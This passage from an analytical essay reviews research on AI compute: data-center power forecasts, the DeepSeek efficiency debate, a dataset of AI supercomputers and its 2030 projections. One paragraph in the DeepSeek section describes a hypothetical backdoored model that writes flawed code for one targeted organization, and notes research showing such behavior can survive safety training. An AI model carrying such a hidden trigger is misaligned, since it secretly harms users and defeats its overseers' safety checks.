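Two more RAND studies look at practical limits. *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) compares 22 possible locations, including 17 Department of Energy sites, and finds that most have only moderate potential. Two of the three best are in Texas. *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (2026) examines shortages of electrical equipment, which can delay a project that already has its permits. For example, gas plants take as little as a year to build, but McGeady and colleagues judged that a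 project ordering turbines in early 2025 was unlikely to run before 2030.

### The DeepSeek essay

The power forecast came out the same week investors began to doubt that AI needed so many chips. DeepSeek had released V3, a language model that matched GPT-4 on standard tests, and reported spending only $5.6 million to train it. Its reasoning model R1, which works through problems step by step before answering, appeared to match OpenAI's o1 at about 4% of the price. Pilz and Heim responded in early February with *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition*, published in Just Security.

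They argued that the $5.6 million was neither comparable with American figures nor surprising. It covered only DeepSeek's final training run, not hardware purchases, salaries or earlier experiments, while the hundreds of millions that American executives mentioned probably included such costs. Better algorithms halved training costs about every eight months, and hardware was getting cheaper. They estimated that a final run for a model at GPT-4's level should have cost about $3 million by then, so DeepSeek had paid almost twice the expected price.

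The estimate is plausible but may be low. Halving every eight months cuts the cost eightfold over two years, and the hardware trend in the 2023 efficiency paper doubles that to sixteenfold. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. A sixteenfold cut would bring that to more than $6 million, though Altman's figure may cover more than the final run. Comparison with newer models supports the estimate less well. EPRI reports that DeepSeek used around 10% as much compute as similarly capable American models. With a halving every eight months, a tenfold saving takes about 27 months, so if those American models came out less than 27 months before it, DeepSeek was ahead of the trend. Under Epoch AI's later guess of a tenfold saving every year, the result would look ordinary.

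Pilz and Heim were more cautious about R1, and acknowledged that DeepSeek might lead in the efficiency of reasoning models. They based this on the price DeepSeek charged, which is weak evidence of efficiency because a company can set prices low to win customers.

The authors then argued that DeepSeek's progress made compute more important. One reason was the performance effect from their 2023 paper, since American companies could apply the same improvements to far larger clusters. They added that reasoning models get predictably better the longer they run. If AI systems come to do the work of employees, a company's compute could determine how many it can deploy and how skilled each one is.

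Later investment supports their view of the demand for compute. The largest cloud companies did not cut back after DeepSeek, and Gartner's figures put the growth in AI servers' electricity use at 84% for 2026. McGeady and colleagues had likewise expected sudden efficiency gains to accompany further growth. Still, heavy spending shows only that companies *believe* compute is decisive. EPRI said larger training runs might eventually improve models too little to justify their cost, though it saw little evidence of a plateau in 2025.

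Pilz and Heim thought the real change was in who supplied the models that anyone could download. If Chinese companies led in open models, they would gain influence abroad, and other countries might build schools or infrastructure on software with built-in censorship. DeepSeek's downloadable model censored less than its online service, but Alibaba's Qwen models already had stronger censorship built in. A developer could also hide a backdoor, for example by training a model to write secure code for most users and flawed code for one organization. Research by Anthropic had shown that such behavior can survive safety training, but Pilz and Heim cited no evidence of a backdoor in DeepSeek's models. Their concern about Chinese leadership has proved justified, since at the end of 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese, some months behind the best closed ones.

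The authors asked the US government to strengthen export controls, restrict the use of Chinese open models in critical systems, and support research on detecting backdoors. The request for stronger controls is the most debatable. DeepSeek had built its models while the controls were in force, smugglers can get around them, and every gain in efficiency makes the chips that reach China more useful. Pilz and Heim replied that DeepSeek would have achieved more with more chips. That is very likely true, but it shows only that controls slow Chinese developers. Whether the delay justifies the controls depends on how long it lasts and what the United States does with the time.

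Being first may also matter less than having one's models widely used. A free model that is a few months behind may be good enough for most businesses, and may spread further than an expensive leading one. The authors partly anticipated this when they wrote about the influence open models bring. They also noted that more chips would have let DeepSeek serve more users, which suggests that export controls can limit adoption as well as training. But that applies mainly to DeepSeek's own online service. Anyone who downloads the model runs it on their own hardware or a cloud provider's, so a shortage of chips in China does little to stop it spreading.

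## The 2025 study of AI supercomputers and its forecasts

Pilz's power forecast and the DeepSeek essay both depended on how fast companies were adding compute, but in early 2025 no comprehensive public dataset showed this for individual AI systems. Pilz and colleagues built one for *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, released that April.

### How the authors built the dataset

The best-known ranking of supercomputers, the Top500, has existed since 1993 but is of little use for tracking AI supercomputers. Participation is voluntary, and companies have little reason to interrupt paying work to run the benchmark. Chinese owners stopped submitting systems in 2022. The benchmark also measures how fast systems calculate with 64-bit numbers, while AI developers mostly use less precise 16-bit or 8-bit ones. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku have similar scores on it, yet Eagle is almost seven times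 as fast at 8-bit precision. Some analysts sell databases of AI systems, but they usually keep their methods private and focus on current systems rather than trends.

Pilz and his coauthors counted all the AI chips on one campus as a single system. They decided against limiting a system to one building because fast connections can link neighboring buildings, and against setting a maximum distance because they rarely knew exact locations. To be included, a system also needed at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer at the time the system first became operational. By March 2025, that threshold was equivalent to about 2,000 H100 chips.

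To find systems, Pilz, Rahman and colleagues ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster", covering January 2019 onward in 12-day steps. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract names and chip counts from over 20,000 web pages, then checked the resulting 2,500 or so candidates by hand. They added systems from the Top500 and from Epoch AI's list of notable models, and two Chinese-language analysts searched for systems in China. The team kept the Chinese search method private because web pages cited in earlier reports had been censored or replaced with malware. The public version, *AI Supercomputers* (2025), omits the names of Chinese systems and rounds their specifications.

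Different results rely on different parts of the dataset:

| Sample | Systems | Use |
|---|---|---|
| All entries | 825 | |
| Entries that meet the definition | 726, including 501 from 2019–2025 | |
| After removing planned, uncertain and possibly duplicate systems | 470 | Shares by owner and country |
| Those operational since 2019 | 389 | |
| Those in the world's top ten when they started | 57 | Growth rates |

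### Growth in performance, cost and power

The performance of leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. The number of chips and the performance per chip each grew about 1.6-fold a year, so each accounted for about half of this growth. The largest traditional supercomputers had improved only 1.45-fold a year since the 1990s.

| Measure | Yearly growth, all leading systems (90% interval) | Companies' systems only |
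|---|---|---|
| Performance at 16-bit precision | 2.54× (2.35–2.74) | 2.69× |
| Number of chips | 1.60× (1.45–1.78) | 1.82× |
| Performance per chip | 1.60× (1.49–1.71) | 1.50× |
| Hardware cost | 1.92× (1.76–2.11) | 2.06× |
| Power | 1.95× (1.77–2.15) | 2.16× |
| Performance per watt | 1.34× (1.25–1.43) | 1.27× |

Power doubled roughly every 13 months, more slowly than performance, because newer chips do more work per watt.

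Colossus, the leading system in March 2025, illustrates how Pilz and his colleagues made their estimates. Its 200,000 chips were probably 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s. At 700 watts each, the chips alone need 140 MW. Pilz and his colleagues multiply this by 2.03 for the other parts of the servers and the network, and by 1.10 for cooling and electrical losses, which gives about 313 MW. They round this to 300 MW, as much as 250,000 American households use. They put the hardware cost at $7 billion, or $35,000 per chip including servers and networking. Buyers rarely disclose prices, and Pilz's team expects such cost estimates to be within a factor of about three of the true figure, so Colossus may have cost between $2 billion and $22 billion.

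The leader in 2019 was Summit, a US government system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips, a power requirement of 13 MW and a cost of about $200 million. Colossus was about 57 times as fast. Each V100 performs up to 1.25 × 10^14 operations per second at 16-bit precision, so Summit's performance was about 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s, as in the paper's table. A footnote in the paper mistakenly gives 3.5 × 10^19, which would make Colossus less than six times as fast.

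The starting date also affects the growth rates. The authors found several large systems from 2017 and 2018 that were well above the later trend, and they could not tell whether these were the largest until 2021 or whether their data missed others. Starting the analysis earlier would probably lower the growth rate for chip numbers. The nine-month doubling therefore best describes the commercial AI boom rather than a long-run trend. It is still often cited. The investment firm BOND charts it as 150% annual growth in its report *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and credits Epoch AI.

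### Who owns the systems, and where they are

Companies owned about 40% of the performance in the dataset in 2019 and 80% in 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%, and a few systems had mixed ownership. The largest public system, El Capitan in California, had 22% of Colossus's performance. The most expensive government systems cost about $600 million each, less than a tenth of the estimated cost of Colossus.

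Pilz and colleagues worried that academics would lose access to the hardware needed to study leading models. Researchers can rent chips from cloud companies, but most cannot afford to rent more than a few thousand.

The United States hosted about 75% of the performance and China 15%. The size of the gap depends on the number format. At 16-bit precision, the American systems had 4.8 times the performance of the Chinese ones. At the lowest precision each chip supports, the United States had 850,000 H100-equivalents, China 110,000 and the European Union 50,000, which makes the American total 7.7 times the Chinese one. The paper's text gives the ratio as "almost 9 times", which matches neither calculation.

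These figures show where systems are located but don't identify their users. By June 2026, for example, Epoch AI listed Anthropic as the user of the original Colossus.

### How far to trust the shares

Pilz and his co-authors estimate that their dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, and coverage varies widely by chip and company. The dataset includes 830,000 of the 2.5–4.5 million H100s and H200s that Nvidia had probably made, but less than 4% of Google's TPUs and none of the roughly one million H20s, a chip Nvidia designed for sale in China. It covers 43% of Meta's H100s, about 3% of the comparable chips at the Chinese company ByteDance, and none of Apple's.

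They still consider the overall shares representative. This is convincing for ownership because the shift toward companies is very large. Companies also disclose less than governments do, so the true shift was probably even larger.

To check their coverage of China, Pilz and his coauthors compared their total for the country with an estimate by the market research firm IDC. They had captured 10–20% of IDC's figure in every year from 2020 to 2024, similar to their coverage worldwide. They found no reliable total for the United States, so they couldn't test whether coverage there was the same. If they had captured 20% of Chinese capacity but only 10% of American capacity, the true American lead would be twice as large as their data showed.

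The data are less reliable for year-to-year changes. Coverage of China rose from 10% to 20% in 2024, so Chinese performance in the dataset grew 3.5-fold that year, while IDC's total grew 1.7-fold. Pilz and his co-authors doubt that China's apparent peak of 40% of world performance in early 2022 was real.

Theoretical performance is also an imperfect measure of what a system can do. Slow connections between chips reduce actual performance, although owners can upgrade the network for perhaps 10–20% of the system's cost. Software also affects performance. AMD's MI300X has a higher theoretical speed than Nvidia's H100, but one analysis found it less useful for large training runs. For running finished models, memory speed can matter more than calculation speed. The H20 has about a seventh of the H100's raw computing power but runs some models about as well. Even if the study covered every H20,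 its measure would therefore understate China's capacity to serve AI users.

### The forecasts for 2030

Pilz and colleagues started from Colossus and multiplied each figure by its yearly growth rate. For power, they used a doubling every year and arrived at about 9 GW in June 2030. The more exact doubling time of 13 months gives nearly the same result over the 63 months from March 2025:

300 MW × 2^(63/13) = 300 MW × 28.8 ≈ 8,600 MW

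The table shows their forecasts for power and the other measures:

| Date | H100-equivalents | Chips | Power | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 (Colossus) | 200,000 | 200,000 | 300 MW | $7 billion |
| June 2026 | 500,000 | 300,000 | 600 MW | $14 billion |
| June 2027 | 1 million | 500,000 | 1 GW | $25 billion |
| June 2028 | 3 million | 800,000 | 2 GW | $50 billion |
| June 2030 | 20 million | 2 million | 9 GW | $200 billion |

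Small differences in the growth rate have a large effect on a five-year forecast. The ends of the 90% interval for power growth give forecasts of 6 GW and 17 GW. The growth rate for companies' systems alone also gives about 17 GW, and there is a good case for using that rate because companies have owned the leading system since 2024.

Pilz and his co-authors thought the chips and the money would probably be available. They estimated that manufacturers would make between 7.4 million and 144 million AI chips in 2030, so a system with two million would need 1–27% of the year's output. The buildings would add about $90 billion to the hardware cost, which was plausible given that Amazon alone planned to spend over $100 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. They concluded that power would probably become the main constraint, since no known industrial facility used even several gigawatts.

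In a separate estimate, Epoch AI and EPRI found that the largest single training run in 2030 would probably need 4–16 GW of power. They took the growth rate of training compute, 4–5-fold a year, and divided it by the growth rates of energy efficiency and training duration. For example, if compute grows 4.5-fold a year, efficiency 1.4-fold and duration 1.15-fold, power has to grow 2.8-fold.

The two results agree well but are not fully independent, since both extrapolate from the same boom and neither models the power supply in detail. They also measure different things. A company can spread one training run across several campuses, or use only part of a campus for it. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company systems had about ten times the performance the largest known training runs needed.

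### The forecasts against the sites of 2026

Leading systems have grown faster than the study predicted. Epoch AI estimates that the largest site, Meta's Prometheus, had 760,000 H100-equivalents at the end of May 2026, while the study forecast 500,000 for June. Part of the difference comes from the forecast table, which seems to include only one year of growth between March 2025 and June 2026. Fifteen months of growth at the study's rate would give about 640,000.

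By November the leader was Colossus 2, a newer site near the original. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts a large Chinese data center at 81,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes this as 7% of Colossus 2. That implies about 1.2 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2, more than the roughly 950,000 that the study's trend gives for November.

The forecast for power was also too low. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists 1,037 MW for Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle and 946 MW for Colossus 2. These figures exclude cooling, which the study's figures include. With Epoch AI's usual allowances for cooling, the two sites need about 1.2 and 1.3 GW, while the study's trend predicted 870 MW. The leading sites passed the 1 GW forecast for June 2027 more than half a year early.

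The comparison is only approximate. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. It also groups buildings up to about 10 km apart, whether or not they share a network, while Pilz and colleagues counted a single campus. Still, the newer data have better coverage. Epoch AI uses satellite images and building permits to track 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. It found some of these sites, including OpenAI's in Abilene, Texas, through the dataset that Pilz and colleagues created.

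Current construction plans suggest that growth in power will slow to the study's original trend. The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should need about 2.7 GW including cooling when it is finished in mid-2028, compared with 2.4 GW on the trend. Reaching 9 GW two years later would require power to more than triple. Epoch AI lists no site of that size, but its list includes only projects that have started construction, and companies can now build a large data center in under two years.

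### Power or chips as the main constraint

James Sanders, the study's second author, later moved to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a policy institute in Washington. In *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (CNAS, 2026), he and two colleagues conclude that power was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, but chip production became the tightest in 2026.

The main cause is that chipmakers invested too little before demand surged. TSMC, which makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, and the major memory manufacturers spent less on new capacity in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022. New factories take two to four years to build. TSMC's production lines for the most advanced AI chips ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 and around 100% by the end of the year. AI chips also need a special kind of memory that takes three to four times as much manufacturing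 capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory.

The rental price of an H100 is higher than it was several years ago, which shows that compute is scarce, but the cause could be a shortage of powered data centers rather than chips. TSMC's full production lines are more direct evidence of a chip shortage, as is its chief executive's statement in January 2026 that the bottleneck was TSMC's wafers, "not the power consumption".

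This weakens the study's optimism about chips more than its forecast about power. Pilz and colleagues asked whether a single leading system could get enough chips, and it evidently could, since the largest sites kept growing faster than predicted. CNAS looked at the whole industry, in which many companies want such systems at once. Pilz and colleagues largely ignored this competition when they compared a single system with the world's chip output. Their power forecast, however, runs to 2030. CNAS expects the chip shortage to last at least through 2026 and possibly for years, but new factories will eventually ease it, and power could then become the tighter limit again. The two constraints also interact, because a company that expects a power shortage orders fewer chips.

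### Export controls and distributed training

In 2025 Pilz and colleagues expected the United States to keep its lead in AI supercomputers for at least six years, mainly because it controlled key steps in chip production. Export controls had limited China to its own chips or less capable American ones, which made large systems more expensive to build, although smugglers may have brought in more than 100,000 chips in 2024.

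Huawei's Horinger site in China runs on Huawei's own chips and needs about two and a half times as much power per unit of computing as Colossus 2, which supports the point about cost. Alibaba's data center in Zhangbei is larger. Epoch AI estimates that it had about 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026.

CNAS argues that the shortage strengthens the case for controls, because every chip sold to China is one fewer for American companies and allies. When sales of Nvidia's H200 to China stalled in March 2026, Nvidia moved the production capacity to newer chips that American companies had ordered. This shift supports the argument while factories are full, but the argument will weaken once supply catches up.

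Pilz and colleagues also expected power shortages to push companies toward distributed training, in which several campuses work on the same model. Google and OpenAI had reportedly already done this for Gemini 1.0 and GPT-4.5. If distributed training becomes common, a list of the largest individual sites will be a less reliable guide to who can train the most powerful models, and a company's total compute will matter more. Outsiders would also need to know the speed of the connections between its campuses, which companies almost never disclose. Pilz and colleagues suggested that governments could require companies to report both their largest systems and the full extent of their infrastructure. They added that intelligence on other countries' compute could help verify a future international agreement on AI.
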